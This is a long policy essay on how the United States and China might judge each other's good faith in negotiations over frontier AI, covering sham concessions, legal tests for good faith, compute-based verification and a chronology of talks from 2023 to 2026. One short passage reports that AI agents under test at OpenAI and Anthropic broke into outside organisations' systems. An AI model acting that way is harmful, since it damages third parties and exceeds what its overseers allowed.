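# Verifying good faith in international negotiations on frontier AI

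## What governments would need to know about each other

Governments have begun to discuss limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Any agreement depends on judging whether a rival that offers to talk is negotiating in good faith, meaning it is willing to reach an agreement and keep it, or bluffing for some other gain, such as delay or publicity. No government can judge this directly. The problem arises mostly between the United States and China, whose officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in 2024, as Camp and Bachman recount in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

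Suppose one of the two governments proposes that, for two years, neither country let anyone on its territory start a training run above an agreed size. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The other government must decide whether to answer, and answering could make it look weak. In *Words of War*, a study of wartime diplomacy, Eric Min finds that the warring sides held no negotiations on about 83 percent of war-days, and he attributes much of this to a fear of looking weak. When Fidel Castro sent Lyndon Johnson a private message in 1964 hoping for talks, he added that Johnson should not read it as weakness. Rivals at peace risk less, but a government that offers to slow its laboratories, or accepts such an offer too quickly, may still look as if it has fallen behind.

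A government judging whether a proposal is made in good faith needs to know three things: whether the proposer wants an agreement, whether it would comply with one, and whether it would still comply after the balance of power had shifted in its favour. The answers can differ. A government that fears it is losing may badly want a limit on its rival and plan to evade the same limit at home. Another may comply honestly for a year, then leave as soon as its engineers find something that makes leaving worthwhile.

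Willingness to settle can also change quickly. In July 1919, Polish and Soviet delegates failed to agree on a border but arranged to meet again in secret, which Min takes as a sign that both sides wanted a settlement. Thirteen months later, while the Battle of Warsaw was still undecided, the two governments' delegates met in Minsk and each side set conditions it expected the other to refuse.

### What a government can hide, say and promise

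Whether the proposer wants an agreement is private information, meaning something a government knows about its own aims and abilities that others cannot observe. Iklé and Leites (1961) give a simple example in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*. Blue and Red are negotiating a disarmament treaty and disagree only about the number of inspections, with Blue wanting more. Blue would rather have no treaty than one with fewer than 12 or 13 inspections, and it guesses that the most Red would accept is somewhere between 18 and 21. If Blue opens by demanding 23 and then comes down to 22, it has given up nothing, because it does not believe Red could accept either number. Iklé and Leites call this a sham concession. A genuine concession is one made within the range where Blue thinks a deal is possible. Red sees only the number fall, so it would need to know Blue's private estimates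 to tell which kind of concession it had received.

Better spying would not entirely reveal the minimum terms another government would accept. Iklé and Leites observe that governments often enter talks without having settled these terms, and that the terms shift as the talks go on, so an informant in the other cabinet might have nothing definite to report.

Declarations don't help much either, though they may deserve more weight than they usually get. An insincere government can say "we want a safe future for all humanity" as easily as a sincere one, which makes the statement cheap talk. The usual advice is to wait for a costly signal, an act that a sincere government will take and a bluffing one will usually find too burdensome. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which two states dispute two issues at once, and finds that cheap talk can then change beliefs considerably.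 This may be relevant to the United States and China, which always have more than one issue between them. But the model concerns threats and resolve, so it doesn't establish that a promise of restraint would carry the same weight.

A government that sincerely intends to keep an agreement may later gain by breaking it, which makes its promise hard to believe. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Min writes that in the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–70), doubts that the opponent would uphold any settlement were so strong that Paraguay and its enemies fought for six years without negotiating. A cap on training runs would raise the same doubt whenever one side expects to be much stronger before the cap expires.

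Present compliance is the easiest of the three matters to address, and it requires monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring means gathering information about what another party does, such as satellite pictures of a new data centre. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is following the rules, for instance whether a run in that data centre exceeded the limit. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a breach.

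A regime can succeed at the first two and fail at the last, a problem Fred Iklé raised in the title of his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" Ford and Feith (2009), in *International Negotiations*, recall that a technical team working for the United Nations confirmed Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, in breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. A special conference met in Paris to address the breach but could not pass a resolution that even named Iraq.

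### Why frontier AI makes the answers harder to get

Governments would first need to account for how fast frontier AI is changing. The computation used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Minimum terms that a cabinet settles in January may no longer make sense by December. The balance of power could shift within the life of a two-year agreement, whereas arms controllers could once expect such shifts to take decades. A limit written in FLOP also becomes less meaningful as developers learn to get the same ability out of less computation.

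The same AI systems serve both civilian and military ends. A model that writes software for a bank can also look for flaws in an enemy's networks, so a government that finds a data center full of chips learns little about what its owner wants it for. This makes it hard to judge a government's motives for proposing an agreement, as well as its compliance with one. If Washington proposes a cap, Beijing cannot easily tell whether Washington wants to reduce danger or hold back Chinese companies, and Washington has the same trouble with a proposal from Beijing.

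Governments owned their missile programmes, but private companies do most frontier AI development, and the ministers who sign a limit may not know in detail what those companies are running. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers could evade some checks by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. A government in breach might therefore be dishonest or only poorly informed.

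A trained model is a set of files, so it can be copied. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a bomber, but a government that promises to delete a model can keep a copy on a drive. A thief can also copy a model while the owner keeps the original. An agreement on new training runs does not affect the models each side already has, and a party that later withdraws can resume development from them.

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement begin with computing hardware, because it is the main part of AI development that outsiders can readily observe. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for treating it as the natural point of control. Frontier developers need it in quantities that fill large, conspicuous sites. Unlike data and algorithms, which can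 be copied, a chip is in one place at a time, and a supplier can withhold it. Outsiders can count chips and measure their speed. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could learn how much computing capacity a site has by counting its chips, but they would need further methods to learn what training runs the chips are used for. The Board also warns that even a site's location or size could give away strategic secrets.

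### What the law means by good faith

International law defines good faith in negotiations by how the parties behave. In its *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969, the International Court of Justice held that West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands had to negotiate the division of the seabed between them with a view to reaching an agreement, and not merely as a formality. The negotiations had to be "meaningful", which they would not be if a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". The Court added that this duty was a special case of a principle underlying all international relations.

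In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, the parties commit to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article does not define what would count as failing to do so.

The fullest statement of the tests for good faith came from a dispute over a country's name. In 1995 Greece and its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, signed an Interim Accord. They agreed to keep negotiating over the name, and Greece agreed not to object to its neighbour joining international organisations under a provisional one. In 2008 Greece objected to North Macedonia's admission to NATO, and North Macedonia sued. Part of Greece's defence was that North Macedonia had broken its own duty to negotiate in good faith. Greece argued that its neighbour had been intransigent and had kept winning recognition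 abroad under the disputed name, which left nothing to negotiate about.

In *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), the International Court of Justice found a duty to negotiate in good faith even though the Accord never mentioned good faith. The Court gathered its tests from eighty years of rulings. A party falls short if it will not contemplate changing its position, breaks off communication or causes delay without justification, or ignores agreed procedures. It must also give reasonable regard to the other party's interests. But it need not reach an agreement, and sixteen years without one did not by themselves show a breach. An accuser needs "clear and convincing evidence", which may be circumstantial.

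Greece lacked the evidence to show the International Court of Justice that North Macedonia had negotiated in bad faith. Leaders on both sides had made inflexible public statements, but the UN mediator had thought the parties were negotiating in earnest. When he proposed the name "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)" in March 2008, North Macedonia was willing to put it to a referendum and Greece rejected it. Greece also lost the wider case, and the Court's summary records that its objection in NATO had breached the 1995 Interim Accord.

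In talks on the proposed cap on training runs, these tests would catch a government that cancels sessions without reason or refuses to discuss any figure but its own. They would miss one that attends every session, answers every letter and comes down from 23 inspections to 22. A sham concession still counts as a modification of position, and a court that looks at conduct has little means of telling it from a real one. The high standard of proof that protects honest governments from convenient accusations also protects careful bluffers. The duty to negotiate covers only the talks, and other rules govern whether a government keeps the resulting treaty. There may also be no court with jurisdiction. The Court could hear North Macedonia's case because the Accord gave it jurisdiction over disputes about the Accord's interpretation and implementation, though not over the name itself. Even with jurisdiction,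 a court would rule too late to help a rival weighing an offer on AI this month.

### Talks held for their side effects

In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Iklé described governments that negotiate for purposes other than agreement, which the courts have trouble detecting. His definition of negotiation, which Jeong quotes in *International Negotiation*, has the parties put forward explicit proposals "ostensibly for the purpose of reaching agreement". The word "ostensibly" allows for other purposes. Talks have consequences whether or not they end in a treaty, which Iklé called side effects, and a government may negotiate for these alone. Min considers Iklé's treatment sound but unsystematic, and adds that such talks can improve a party's position for when they fail. Four of these motives are easy to imagine in negotiations on AI.

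The most obvious reason to negotiate in bad faith is to gain time. Ford and Feith, who want American officials to weigh the costs of talking as well as the benefits, point to Iran. By their account, a deal with three European governments in late 2003 held off sanctions until 2006, and in the meantime Iran completed a uranium conversion plant at Esfahan and installed its first centrifuges at Natanz. A similar delay could allow more progress in AI. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, a party that keeps building through two years of talks would end them with training runs sixteen times as large as those it began with. Washington could suspect Beijing of stalling until Chinese chipmakers catch up, while Beijing could suspect Washington of stalling until the American lead is too large to close.

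Construction during talks is weak evidence that a government is negotiating in bad faith. A July 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment advises the United States to improve its alternatives to an agreement while it negotiates. A sincere government that followed this advice would look much like one that was stalling.

Propaganda in negotiations is aimed at audiences outside the talks. In late 1948 Israel helped draft a Security Council resolution calling for a negotiated peace, and Min argues that it did so expecting the Arab states to reject the text and take the blame. A government could similarly propose a worldwide cap on training runs on terms that sound generous but that its rival is certain to refuse.

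Talks may also be aimed at an audience at home or among allies. When several NATO members wanted to cut their forces in the 1970s, the United States forestalled the cuts by suggesting joint reductions with the Warsaw Pact. By Min's account, both Washington and Moscow encouraged the resulting talks while intending them to make little progress. An administration under pressure to regulate its AI companies could likewise say that it must first see what the other side will agree to.

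Intelligence gathering is harder to keep out of AI talks than either of these, because even honest talks have to be technical. Delegates cannot discuss where to set a limit without some idea of what their own laboratories can do, and the figure a delegation resists most is a clue to what those laboratories plan. A Chinese team that asks how Americans would detect a hidden training run, or an American team that asks how China counts its chips, would learn something useful even if the talks collapsed, but a sincere negotiator would need to ask the same questions.

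In AI negotiations, sanctions relief mainly means relief from export controls on advanced chips. China could demand a pause in new American controls as a condition of continuing to negotiate, import what it needed during the pause, and then let the talks fail. The United States could offer the possibility of looser controls, with no intention of granting them, to get Beijing to delay restrictions on the minerals that chipmakers use. In both cases the deceptive government benefits before any treaty is signed, so a government that fears this tactic has reason to look closely at what it must concede just to keep the talks going.

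## Proposed and actual talks on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Researchers, company executives and the Chinese government have proposed international arrangements for frontier AI. The proposals differ in what they would restrict and in what a government would have to believe about its rival before signing. In their talks, the United States and China have discussed much smaller steps, chiefly a way to warn each other of accidents.

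### What the proposals ask governments to believe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, published the strictest of these drafts in November 2025. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That limit is about a twentieth of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring, and could use at most 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about two ordinary AI servers, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

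MIRI's draft assumes that the two governments distrust each other, and it relies on checks. Each government would have to believe that inspectors and spies would find hidden chips, and that the other members would act if any were found. It would also have to accept a ban on some kinds of research, even though research leaves fewer traces than a data centre. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

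Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in a 2025 paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers could exceed an agreed compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty would be easier to sign than MIRI's ban because nobody would have to stop immediately, but for the same reason signing it would be weaker evidence of good faith. A government that meant to ignore an order to pause would lose little by joining. A rival would have to trust that government to halt its own best laboratory, perhaps years later, on the judgment of a body that includes foreign officials.

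The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent figures backed in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do or be used for, such as making nuclear launch decisions. It called for robust enforcement but left the terms to governments. A government could accept some of these red lines without slowing its laboratories, and may have no wish to cross them. Its agreement would then reveal little about whether it would accept a more demanding limit.

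Two proposals from 2026 use "pacing" to mean deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, without necessarily stopping it. They are "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July, and "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published in September by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The first step requires no trust in China, and Anthropic committed to it unilaterally. Global cooperation requires as much trust as a treaty would, since a company that slows down has to trust that foreign competitors are slowing down too.

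Chinese President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. China wants the United Nations at the centre of rule-making, an equal right for every country to develop AI, and AI kept under human control. It also opposes technological barriers, which in practice means American export controls. Neither proposal sets a numerical limit on the size of training runs. The United States could accept them only if it believed that China's appeal for equal access was more than a way to get restricted chips.

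### Geneva, and two years without another round

The official record begins in November 2023, when the United States and China joined the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 28 countries and the European Union that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each government published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, and presented itself as the party with a legitimate complaint. According to the White House, the American delegates stressed that AI systems must be safe and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, its delegates objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

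The two sides still dispute who came prepared to discuss safety. In a common American account, Washington sent people who could talk about technical risks and met diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls. The Chinese readout gives some reason to doubt this. A diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, but it also included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Outsiders can confirm which institutions attended but not what anyone said, because neither government released a transcript. The American complaint also doesn't settle whether China was negotiating in good faith, because a government that saw the chip controls as the main obstacle to cooperation would have raised them whether or not it cared about safety.

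In 2024, the United States and China each backed the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. On 16 November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. But the two presidents did not define human control or arrange any way to check it, and outsiders still have to rely on each military's own account of how its command system works.

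The United States and China held no second round of talks for 28 months after Geneva. Donald Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025, and the two governments spent much of that year in a trade dispute. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025. China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both then suspended their measures under a truce. Each side had therefore seen the other withdraw a serious restriction in exchange for a concession.

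### Beijing, New York and Washington

When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The former American officials Chow quoted favoured the talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is one of the side effects that Iklé described. The first session took four months to arrange.

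Meanwhile, AI agents had caused several accidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three organisations during tests. These incidents gave both governments a reason to want early warnings from each other, whatever they thought of each other's aims.

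On 20 September the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. Bessent told reporters that the meeting was successful and focused on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Bessent had proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

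The Chinese account mentions AI but places it within trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, a Xinhua report edited by Zhang (2026), describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" between the two teams during consultations on economic and trade issues. Four days later a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called it the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva meeting had come earlier. Foreign-policy officials ran the talks in 2024, but by 2026 the officials discussing AI safety were the same ones bargaining over tariffs, so either government could more easily trade progress on one for a concession on the other.

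Both governments thus confirmed that they had met and discussed AI. At that point, the content of the American proposal rested on American accounts.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. EconoTimes (2026) noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that officials had also not explained who would staff the line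 or what would happen after an alert.

China confirmed the dialogue soon afterwards and called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). There was a small disagreement over what to call the technology. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports a White House statement that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. This claim can be checked against Chinese officials' later statements, which still used "artificial intelligence" in November and December. Beijing may have agreed only that Washington could use its own term. The name matters little, but the two governments gave different public accounts of a very simple point from the same meeting.

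Beijing revealed another result of the visit, that the two militaries were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents. They were still working on it in November, and The Korea Times, in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), attributed the slow progress to differing views within the American administration.

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This went beyond the alerts he had proposed in September. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. According to Phoenix TV's summary of the speeches in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), Xie called for cooperation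 in trade, technology and culture and for careful management of differences. Only Bessent mentioned a plan to discuss testing.

Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thought the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He believed an idea that had become American policy was an obstacle to that discussion.

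### Shenzhen and the chip restrictions of 16 November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule took effect on the day of the meeting. According to CNA, it required exporters to get licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States.

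The restriction could affect a large share of China's computing power. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, in The Straits Times, cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. The article adds that the effect will depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces the rule. It also reports that China officially responded that the curbs violated understandings between the two leaders and that countermeasures might follow. Outsiders can't check the rule against a private understanding, so they have only Beijing's word that a promise was broken.

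On the American side, Trump had put off tougher chip limits, according to US media reports cited by CNA, and he told reporters that it would be unwise to insult China just before arriving. The same week he suggested that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips, an advanced Nvidia line, in two or three years, once better chips existed. A Chinese official could read all this as restraint or as a threat kept in reserve.

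According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The readout also included a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI and drug control, as The Straits Times noted in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The readout did not mention AI chips. The White House had not published a readout when the first reports appeared, so Trump's own remarks served as the American account.

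Trump's remarks on regulation are hard to reconcile. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in a speech to the APEC leaders, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together. Press accounts also differ on what the two men agreed. In one, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, instead reported "minimum guardrails" and added that the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Chinese readout supports the general claim that the two want to cooperate on AI, but press accounts of it don't mention guardrails. Trump is the only source for the claim that Xi wants moderate regulation.

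Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen a day later, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, carried at length in the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, described the agreement in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing a target. He then said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, which would not cover the drone's choice as long as a person had ordered the operation.

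VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) set the Chinese account beside Bessent's. In the Chinese account, Xi urged both countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but did not mention armed forces. His words are compatible with Bessent's, but they repeat what Beijing had been proposing since 2023 and don't confirm a new military commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation from either government of how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

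Both governments published the Lima statement of 2024. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, who also met in Shenzhen, issued a joint statement on nuclear risk reduction, UN reform and energy supplies, so the leaders could put commitments in writing when they wanted to. The military understanding may have gone unpublished for an innocent reason, for example because it was only a brief exchange that Bessent later summarised generously. An outsider cannot distinguish that from a firm private promise that one side preferred not to publish.

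Bessent also said that competition over AI would continue despite the understanding, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. He leads the AI dialogue for Washington, but according to The Straits Times his department also helped draft the latest chip curbs, which restrict China's access to compute. This gives Chinese officials an obvious reason to ask whether the American offer to talk is sincere, though it doesn't prove the offer is insincere.

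### The round due by November

A simple test of the September announcement is whether the next dialogue took place on time. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set it for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin still described the meeting as due that month.

There is no public confirmation that the round took place, and no outcome is on record. Neither government is known to have issued a readout by early December, and the date comes from a single report published in advance. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the round. If they postponed it, the delay alone would not be enough to tell which government caused it or why. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, had already told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably fallen after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly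 diverted to China. She said Chinese officials could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

Military contacts are better documented. The Korea Times gives dates and places for two working groups that month, one in Washington on 2 and 3 November on crisis communications, and one in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Both belong to established series of meetings, whereas the AI dialogue had no such series and its September session was part of a larger trade meeting.

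Both governments mixed friendly and hostile acts in the weeks after Shenzhen. On 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times notes that Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Soon afterwards a Chinese airline company ordered 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit. Outsiders can confirm these acts, but they concern the trade truce and are only indirect evidence about AI.

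Relations then worsened again. The Trump administration announced plans for 20 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, which was consistent with its earlier deal with Beijing, and warned that it could double them if trade talks collapsed. On 30 November China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots, citing national security. Hours later, three US government departments warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

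On 1 December the American and Chinese governments gave opposite descriptions of American policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in Washington that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability. The same day China's commerce ministry said that American rules on chips and overseas computing power were an attempt to suppress China's AI development, as Global Times reported in *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. The published rules do not show the motive behind them. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, for the fourth time that year.

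## The view that the other side is not negotiating sincerely

Some people in Washington and Beijing conclude from this record that the other government does not mean what it says about safety. Those in Washington believe that China wants technology, or limits that only its rivals will obey, while those in Beijing believe that the United States is using safety as a pretext to hold China back.

### The American case against Beijing

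Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He puts China eight months behind the United States and thinks Beijing considers the gap closable. He therefore believes China's leaders worry more about falling further behind than about a terrorist with a dangerous model, and that they treat safety dialogues as a way to get the technology they lack. His main evidence is that China's delegates complained in Geneva about chip controls.

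McGuire also cites China's attitude to arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which McGuire thinks made American and Soviet leaders serious about arms control. He concludes that an effective agreement cannot be reached while China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking its word.

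McGuire's claim is about incentives, so he can say what would change his mind. He accepts that both countries want to keep terrorists from building biological weapons with AI, and that this will eventually require cooperation. He would allow a dialogue now if it covered only safety and Washington tightened export controls at the same time. But he calls any agreement with China "impossible to verify", while expecting that a China that had fallen much further behind would comply for fear that superior American models would detect a breach. If better models could detect a breach, verification is difficult rather than impossible.

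*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, predicts that China would eagerly sign a treaty but says that "Beijing intends to cheat." Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing knows that the rule of law would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Limits that looked equal on paper would then bind only American companies. China also trails in the leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

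Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification nearly hopeless, since a model can switch between harmless and harmful uses without any change that an inspector could see. (They note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument.) This is a good argument against rules on how people use models, but it is weaker against a cap on training runs, because an inspector would check how much computation a site performs, regardless of how the model is later used. They also argue that export controls on hardware are being evaded, citing allegations that traders disguised the destination of restricted chips and attempts by Chinese organisations to access such chips through cloud services. But their own alternative is to deny China those chips through stricter export controls, which would have to prevent the same evasion.

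Some who hold this view would allow almost no cooperation. They consider multilateral frameworks "a diversion at best" and argue that the United States should restrict its adversaries' access to frontier AI and move as fast as it can.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reaches a milder conclusion without claiming to know what Beijing intends. Its *AI Dialogue with China* advises the administration to talk but sign nothing. A party that keeps its promises loses if a rival leaves the treaty after others have built their plans around it, as Japan did with naval limits in the 1930s, or stays in and cheats secretly, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. R Street thinks AI is especially exposed to both dangers because outsiders cannot tell a compliant research programme from a violating one. It would still allow regular talks, voluntary norms, crisis channels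 and efforts to reach consensus on military AI, since none of these constrains American companies.

R Street's argument is harder to dismiss than the other two because it requires only that cheating be possible. For the same reason, a Chinese official who doubted that Washington would keep a promise could adopt nearly all of it.

### The Chinese case against Washington

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Xi Jinping had expressed the worry more formally in July, when he called for AI to remain under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026), in the state-run Beijing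 Review, restated this as opposition to using national security as a blanket reason to reject AI cooperation.

In the Economist article *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. He traces this scepticism to the nineteenth century, when foreign powers imposed what China calls the "unequal treaties" on it. Officials remain wary of deals that could slow China's development or fix it in second place. The article also reports that some in China see requests for safety data as a ruse to take technical secrets. This fear has a practical basis because, as Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes, data for monitoring a model's safety are hard to distinguish from information that matters for developing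 one.

The best evidence for the containment charge is the history of the chip controls. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces them to an idea from safety research called "compute governance", whose proponents wanted to restrict computing hardware so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. By this account, they narrowed their focus to China around 2021 and 2022, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls. In March 2025 Anthropic, whose founding mission was safety, urged the American government to keep stringent chip controls on countries such as China. The article doesn't show that these people were insincere about safety, since someone can honestly think AI is more dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian state. But a Chinese official can cite the controls as a case where a safety idea became a restriction on China.

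A strategist in Beijing who believed that safety talks were a cover for containment could also cite American critics of China. McGuire, who used to run this policy, wants Washington to hold safety talks while it widens its lead to 18 or 24 months. Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over."

Chinese writing from outside the talks shows how this looks within China. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more of?"), an essay in the Party journal Red Flag Manuscript, Yang Jianlei (2026) laments that foreigners still control China's supply of high-end training chips. He hopes that an "external blockade" will push the country to develop its own methods. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) object to modelling AI governance on nuclear arms control.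 They argue that the two technologies differ in substance and that a Cold War frame ignores every country except the two largest. They still want global cooperation on AI safety. A Chinese delegation that rejected an American plan copied from the Soviet talks might therefore be objecting to the nuclear analogy rather than to limits as such.

### Conduct that fits either reading

Dodge and Hochberg think a country that is behind gains from limits, whereas Zhao's strategists fear that limits would keep it behind. Both can be right, because the effect depends on the type of limit. Suppose the largest American training run uses 10 units of compute and the largest Chinese run uses 3. A ceiling of 10 units would prevent the Americans from training anything larger while the Chinese caught up. A rule letting each country enlarge its biggest run by a fifth every year would keep the ratio at 10 to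 3. If Beijing proposed the ceiling and Washington the growth rule, each government would see the other's proposal as self-serving, even though both might want a deal.

Chinese diplomats have also floated a pause in AI development, according to the Economist article. A pause that everyone observed would leave China in second place. Beijing might propose one because it is worried about AI or because it plans to cheat, and no one can tell which from the proposal alone.

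China's demand about export controls is similarly ambiguous. People familiar with the Geneva talks told The Economist that the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. A bluffing government would do this to get chips, but a sincere one might also ask for something in return, as in any bargaining.

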